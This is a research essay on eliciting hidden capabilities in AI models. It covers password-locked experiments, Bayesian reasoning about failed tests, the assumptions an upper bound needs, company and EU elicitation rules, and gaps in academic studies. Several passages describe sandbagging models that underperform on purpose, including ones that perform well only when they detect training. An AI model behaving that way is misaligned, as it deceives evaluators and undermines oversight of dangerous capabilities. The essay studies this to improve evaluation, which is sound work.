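Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this objection. Earlier research had suggested that fine-tuning changes models only superficially, so a skill hidden by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to recover. They therefore trained small models from scratch to apply simple functions to short lists of numbers, with some of the models' skills hidden from the start. Unlocking these skills took two to four times as much data as unlocking skills hidden by later fine-tuning, but still only a small number of demonstrations. This eases the concern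 about the method of hiding, but results from an 18-million-parameter model on a toy task are limited evidence about large systems.

They concede several other differences. They had trained their models specifically to do well on the hidden task, so good answers may have been easier to elicit than in an ordinary model. The visible answers, though poor, were real attempts at the task, so reinforcement learning could build on them. A model with a naturally hidden skill might never produce a success to reinforce.

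Taylor and colleagues add that a model that underperforms for its own reasons might resist training in ways theirs did not. It could perform well whenever it recognized it was being trained, then underperform again in tests. They advise caution in applying their results to future systems, but still recommend training on the tested task because it removes both accidental and deliberate underperformance.

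The results for the harder-to-unlock models in *The Elicitation Game* only partly answer the objection. Fine-tuning worked on these models too, but they also had a complete skill that someone had hidden on purpose.

Results are mixed for skills that nobody deliberately hid. In the auditing contest, one demonstration raised ordinary models' scores by 10 points, and the 40 examples that helped PaLM 2 follow instructions in 11 languages also seem to have corrected a habit. But eight worked solutions in Swahili did little for Qwen 2.5, which had trouble understanding the questions, unlike the models with passwords. The password experiments are therefore a good guide to models that have a whole skill but don't use it. A model that lacks part of the skill probably needs more help than the models in those experiments did.

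## When can an evaluator conclude that a model lacks a skill?

If a test in Amharic can miss a model's ability to draw inferences, a test of hacking or chemistry might also miss skills the model has. How likely that is depends partly on whether a change of language resembles the other ways a test can differ from the model's training text.

### Where the comparison with languages holds

An unfamiliar test format can hide a skill, much as an unfamiliar script can. GPT-OSS-120B's average score on the same reading questions almost doubled when it could write out its reasoning first. Another model's score in Polish fell sharply when researchers changed little more than the accents and special characters, apparently because the text no longer looked like the model's pretraining data. If a model learned about industrial control software from manuals and forum posts, an evaluator who asks it for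 a one-word verdict on a screenshot could easily underestimate what it knows.

Technical terms could play the same role within a language that shared vocabulary plays between languages. Models recall facts better when names in the question are spelled as they were in the source text. A model might therefore fail a question about a pump controller if the evaluator describes the device in general terms and the manuals use a model number. This is a reasonable conclusion for recall but only a guess for reasoning. Kallini and colleagues saw inference scores collapse when two languages had no tokens in common, but two English descriptions of the same job share most of their words. A proper test would teach a model a procedure in one set of technical terms and test it in another, keeping everything else the same.

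The comparison is weakest for rare topics, which resemble languages with a small pretraining share. Oji and colleagues found that facts about subjects with few mentions in the English text barely carried over into Persian, so models probably do badly on rare topics in general. But doing badly doesn't mean that a model has a hidden skill, as Qwen 2.5's trouble with Swahili showed. A Swahili mathematics problem also has an exact English counterpart, which the model may know how to solve, while an obscure laboratory technique may have no well-documented equivalent. A model that fails on a rare topic is therefore more likely to lack the skill altogether than one that fails in a rare language.

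### Without an English score

Developers usually test for dangerous capabilities in three areas, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. These are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated hacking, and autonomous AI research. For these skills, evaluators rarely have a comparison like the English score that showed the Amharic result was wrong.

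This affects what they should conclude when an attempt at elicitation fails. Let *h* be the probability, before the attempt, that the model has the skill, and let *d* be the probability that the method brings the skill out if it is there. If the method never produces a false success, the probability that the model has the skill after a failed attempt is

*h*(1 − *d*) / [*h*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)]

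With some invented numbers, the results are:

| Case | *h* | *d* | Probability of a hidden skill after a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference in Amharic, after a high English score | 90% | 80% | 64% |
| Hacking, with a good method | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| Hacking, with a poor method | 10% | 20% | 8% |

Even after a good method fails, the evaluator with the English score should still think that the model probably has the skill. The evaluator of hacking, who has no such score, can be fairly confident that the model lacks it. The missing score removes a warning that the test may be wrong, but it also removes the main reason to believe in a hidden skill. The cross-lingual results are therefore not a reason to distrust every failed test.

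However, nobody knows *d* for most dangerous skills. Researchers could estimate it in the experiments with languages and passwords because they knew which models had the skill. If the method is poor, a failed attempt lowers the probability that the model has the skill only from 10% to 8%, which is hardly worth the effort. Even 2% may be too high if the skill is making a biological weapon.

Evaluators can use other comparisons in place of the English score. If a model can break into simple practice systems, it probably has some of the skills needed to break into real ones. An unusually low score on one dangerous task also looks suspicious when the model does well on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. These comparisons are less exact than comparing a task with its translation, because two programming tasks that look equally hard to a person may not be equally hard for a model.

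### When nobody can write the demonstrations

In the password experiments, a single good demonstration often recovered most of a hidden skill, but weak demonstrations didn't recover all of it, however many there were. For dangerous skills, good demonstrations are hard to get. Few people can design a pathogen or break into a well-defended network, and a written demonstration would itself be dangerous. An expert could also need weeks to demonstrate a long project.

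The best human demonstration may be the wrong one for a model. A programmer might think for an hour and write one careful program, while an AI agent could try two hundred variations in that time and keep the fastest. Training the agent to imitate the programmer could make it worse.

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model can find its own methods and only needs a score for each attempt. In a hacking exercise, a program can check whether the model got in. A plan for a laboratory experiment is harder to score, since evaluators don't want to test a dangerous plan by carrying it out. Graders who can't tell an excellent plan from a decent one will give both the same score, so the training won't push the model toward its best work. Reinforcement learning also can't help a model that never succeeds, as in the password experiments.

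### Tasks with many steps

Most serious harms would take many steps, and the chance of completing them all can be very sensitive to small changes in reliability. If a task has *n* steps and the model succeeds at each with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability

*pⁿ*

A model that is 90% reliable on each step of a 20-step task completes the whole task 12% of the time. At 95% reliability it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. A better prompt that halved the error rate on each step from 10% to 5% would triple the score on the whole task, even though it had revealed very little about any single skill.

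A second attempt at each step would help even more if the model could recognize its own mistakes. Its reliability per step would rise from 90% to 1 − 0.1², or 99%, and its success rate on the whole task from 12% to 82%. So the time limit and the tools available for checking results can matter as much as the model's knowledge.

A score of zero on a multi-step task is hard to interpret, because failing a single step can cause it. The evaluator can test each step separately, supplying the correct result of the previous one. If the model passes 19 of 20 steps, the evaluator knows which one it can't do and can ask whether an attacker could do it instead. But this doesn't test the planning that connects the steps. The cross-lingual experiments don't raise this problem, since their questions usually took a few minutes at most.

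### Why a failed attempt may give only a lower bound

Many evaluators hold that elicitation can show only the minimum a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI takes this view because elicitation methods keep improving, as does scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages. Users can apply the new methods to a model that evaluators tested with the old ones.

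Even without new methods, users may try more often than the evaluator did. If a model succeeds at a task three times in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts has a 74% chance of seeing no success, while someone who makes 1,000 has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This matters more for tasks where users can recognize a success. A hacker can often tell immediately that an attempt has worked, but someone with a thousand mostly faulty laboratory protocols can't tell right away which ones work.

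Taken literally, though, the lower-bound view would make testing almost useless for showing that a model is safe, because no number of failures could count as evidence that the model lacks a skill. An evaluator would have to suspect that even a tiny model has an expert's hidden knowledge of chemistry. Developers don't reason that way in practice. OpenAI also intends its evaluations to "approximate the full capability" that an attacker could extract from the model, so it treats a result as its best estimate of present capability and as a minimum for future capability. This is reasonable, but the estimate of present capability needs its own support.

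### What an upper bound requires

The opposing view is that fine-tuning a model on the task can support an upper bound on its ability. If the model still fails after training on good examples, it probably can't do the task, or at least won't do it in ordinary use.

A bound of this kind applies only to particular people and conditions. To claim that attackers couldn't get more out of a model, evaluators need at least as much skill, time and money as the attackers they have in mind. Fifty specialists working for three months can probably stand in for a lone criminal, but not for everyone who might work on a model after its developer has published the weights. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the tests when better methods appear and restrict the model if necessary, but nobody can recall weights after they are published.

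Attackers' efforts aside, the model itself might do better in use than it did in the test. To rule that out, evaluators have to make five assumptions:

1. Whatever holds the model back in the test also holds it back on the training tasks.
2. The demonstrations or marks are good enough to penalize poor performance.
3. Training then removes the underperformance.
4. The model has at least as much time, help and equipment in the test as it would have in use.
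5. The test tasks are no harder than the real ones they stand for.

The contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and FAR.AI showed how the first assumption can fail. One model, Oak, underperformed only on hacking, and a demonstration of general reasoning did not improve its hacking. Choosing the training tasks at random doesn't fully solve the problem when there are few tasks. Suppose an evaluator trains on a random five of ten dangerous tasks and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is an even chance that the evaluator never trains on that task and records a genuine ability as absent.

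Whether the second assumption holds depends on the skill. For programming, evaluators can get excellent solutions to exercises or have a program mark the model's own attempts. The assumption is doubtful for dangerous skills that few people have, and it will become more doubtful as models overtake the experts who write the demonstrations.

The evidence for the third assumption is encouraging but limited. A habit such as "do badly on questions about hacking" is a simple rule, so a small change to the model may be enough to remove it. In the auditing contest, one demonstration of the tested task restored the performance of both underperforming models. But a method that failed on 78% of such models would still succeed on both about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that a method fails on no more than 5% of models, researchers would need 59 successes in 59 models. The other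 password experiments add more cases, but researchers hid the skills in similar ways, so the results aren't independent.

Training can also fail for reasons unrelated to sandbagging. The learning rate may be wrong, or the training may damage the model. Ordinary fine-tuning may also fail to bring out some abilities. For example, an agent that works on one project for a month might improve as it learns from its own notes. Evaluators can't easily train on month-long projects, so they might never see how good it would become.

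The fourth assumption is mainly about money, and an evaluator can check it by comparing the test with the most generous conditions a user could afford. The fifth needs judgement from subject experts. For example, a model might fail a test that requires it to design a new chemical process when an attacker would need only an existing one.

Fine-tuning may also teach a model a skill it didn't have. An evaluator has to rule this out to show that the skill was latent, but it matters much less when setting an upper bound on what the model could do before training, because it can only make the estimate too high. The bound can become useless, however, if the task is too easy to learn. Almost any model can learn to win noughts and crosses against an opponent that always plays the same way, so a score of 100% after training wouldn't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

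Evaluators can roughly estimate *d* by testing the whole procedure on models with deliberately hidden skills. Because these tests only check whether evaluators can recover an ability that someone has already seen, they can't establish whether a model has abilities beyond those its makers have brought out.

These assumptions are plausible enough to support a negative conclusion when a skill is well defined and can be graded reliably. Suppose a model is trained on several hundred programming exercises with good solutions, then fails a set of similar exercises despite having suitable tools and a hundred attempts at each. An evaluator can reasonably conclude that it lacks the skill for practical purposes. The case for concluding that a model can't help to make a biological weapon is much weaker, because the demonstrations are poor, the grading is uncertain and the test tasks may not resemble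 the real ones. An evaluator who can't defend the assumptions should report that attempts to elicit the skill failed, and describe those attempts.

### How deeply is a skill hidden?

Evaluators could measure how much work it takes to bring out a skill, instead of deciding whether it is present or absent. Some AI safety researchers describe latent skills as shallow or deep depending on how much work this takes. A skill that appears after one demonstration is shallow. One that needs an elaborate prompt, a complicated training procedure or weeks of expert work is deep, and ordinary users are unlikely to come across it.

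The proposal suits risk assessment because evaluators estimate how much data and computing it takes to bring out a skill, instead of deciding whether the model already has it. If it takes ten examples and an hour of computing, a developer should assume that anyone who can fine-tune the model can do the same. If it takes 10,000 expert demonstrations, the developer can consider who has them. For this purpose it doesn't matter much whether the training reveals the skill or teaches it, since an attacker ends up with the same model.

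No single scale measures how deeply a skill is hidden. Morris and colleagues' 13-parameter update brought out about twice as much with reinforcement learning as with supervised fine-tuning, so the same skill would look more deeply hidden to someone who used only supervised fine-tuning. Excess description length would put long and short demonstrations on a common scale, but it depends on the training method and doesn't measure how long a person would need to find a prompt that works.

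A model's habits further complicate the measurement, as Gemma 3's habit of answering in the language of the question did. No measure of depth can by itself distinguish a very deep skill from an absent one, because training with enough data will give a model a skill it never had. To tell the two apart, evaluators need a comparable model that is known to lack the skill.

Depth might also help researchers forecast what later models will do. One rule of thumb is that a skill that takes great effort to elicit now will appear with little effort two or three models later. Researchers could check this on old models by measuring how much training it took to elicit a skill in each generation and noting when a plain prompt became enough. The rule is a guess until someone does this, but it is useful for deciding which failed tests to repeat first.

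### What laws and company policies require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains the most explicit rule on elicitation. Under Appendix 3.2, companies that follow the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods and minimize the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. Following the code is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but they can also do so in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later.

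METR found clauses on elicitation in 7 of the 12 company policies it compared in December 2025. One of them was version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8. These are the main requirements:

| Document | Requirements for elicitation |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.2 | State-of-the-art methods, such as changes to computing time, tools and scaffolding, fine-tuning and prompt engineering |
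| OpenAI, version 2 | The most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolding; fine-tuning where users will have that access |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | An effort to provide appropriate scaffolding and other additions |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Tests without safety training that could hide a skill; at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and refusing less |
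| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No particular method; published reports on evaluations and their results |

None of these documents sets a score or an amount of effort at which evaluators may conclude that a skill is absent. The phrase "state-of-the-art" in the EU code lets the standard rise as methods improve, but a company and a regulator could easily disagree about what it covers. Google DeepMind's clause is weaker because a company can seek to provide appropriate scaffolding and still do little. Microsoft's clause is unusually specific about training. It includes fine-tuning a model to improve the capability being tested, the method best supported by the password experiments.

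Only one of the company clauses that METR quotes mentions language. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, says it may test models made for a particular language, such as Arabic or Hindi, in that language. The word "may" makes this testing optional, and the clause doesn't cover general-purpose models whose knowledge is easier to reach in another language.

Anthropic's requirements have become less specific over time. Its first policy, from 2023, included a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a requirement to match the efforts of potential attackers, because it had found that fixed methods quickly became outdated. Since a complete rewrite in February 2026, the policy has relied on Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The company promises to put significant effort into investigating the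 case that its models are dangerous. Outside experts must review a report if it covers models above a high threshold for automating AI research and its public version omits important information. Anthropic's board of trustees can also request a review. Publishing the evidence may be a better safeguard than a fixed rule, but only if the reports describe the elicitation in enough detail for readers to judge it.

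A rule doesn't guarantee good practice either. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some tests under the first version lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low. Companies also have some freedom to change these rules. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and explains how it meets its legal duties in a separate document. OpenAI (2026) published a similar document in May, which still builds on its *Preparedness Framework*. By August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

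Developers report taking different measures in different tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared eight companies' reporting with the EU code. The reported measures included flexible token limits in hacking tests and, in some weapons tests, pass@5, which counts a success if any of five attempts succeeds. Five attempts are better than one, but a model that succeeds 2% of the time would still fail all five about nine times out of ten.

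### When a developer can't rule a skill out

As models improve, developers increasingly report that they can no longer show that a model lacks a skill. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI similarly announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. This wording let OpenAI warn the public before the evidence was complete, without claiming that the ability was present or absent.

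Twenty-five days later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security holes and develop attacks on many well-defended targets without human direction. OpenAI attributed its conclusion to more evidence and additional evaluations. These may have included better elicitation or just more tests, so the case doesn't show how large the elicitation gap had been. It does show that it would have been risky to treat an inconclusive result in early August as a sign that the skill was missing. Tools and access matter too, because the same model could have scored much lower without them.

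### Claims about AI in academic studies

Academic researchers also publish conclusions about what AI can't do, usually with less elicitation than the developers use. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how common the problem is. From 112,303 search results, an AI model selected 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied tasks, mostly in medicine, law, programming, education and science.

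One study compared the best model in each paper with the most capable model publicly available when the paper's tests were run. It measured capability on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests and gives GPT-5 a value of 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. These figures exclude publication delays, because the comparison uses the date of testing.

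The size of the gap is uncertain. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of testing, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it for most of the others. Among 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was just 3.52 points. This gap may be smaller because errors in the estimated dates inflated the overall figure, or because researchers who report their methods carefully may also choose better models. The search also missed some relevant papers.

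Testing an old or cheap model is a separate problem from poor elicitation. Researchers who test a weak model thoroughly may describe it correctly and still mislead readers about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class instead of about the particular models tested.

Poor elicitation is hard to detect when papers omit details of how they tested a model. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on models that can reason before answering stated whether reasoning was on. That setting changed GPT-OSS-120B's score on reading questions by 41 points. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, in which 96.9% gave the model version but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt.

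Several small weaknesses can compound, as errors do in a long task. If nine settings each preserve 95% of a model's performance and their effects multiply, 63% of it remains. At 90% each, 39% remains. Gringras and Salahshoor also construct an example from published programming scores in which about 12% remains. The 12% is an illustration rather than a measurement because, as they point out, real settings interact and some of their comparisons changed the model as well as the setting.

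Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests with stronger models or better elicitation, so their audit can't show how many of the negative findings were wrong. A newer model might fail some of the same tasks. The audit does show that readers often lack the information they need to judge such findings. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist of 13 items, including the exact version of the model, the date, the prompt, the tools and the reasoning setting. In their invented example, a study tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, and the resulting headline is that AI fails at clinical diagnosis. If the abstract included those details, a doctor would know that the study had tested one small model under one set of conditions, and another researcher could repeat it under better ones.
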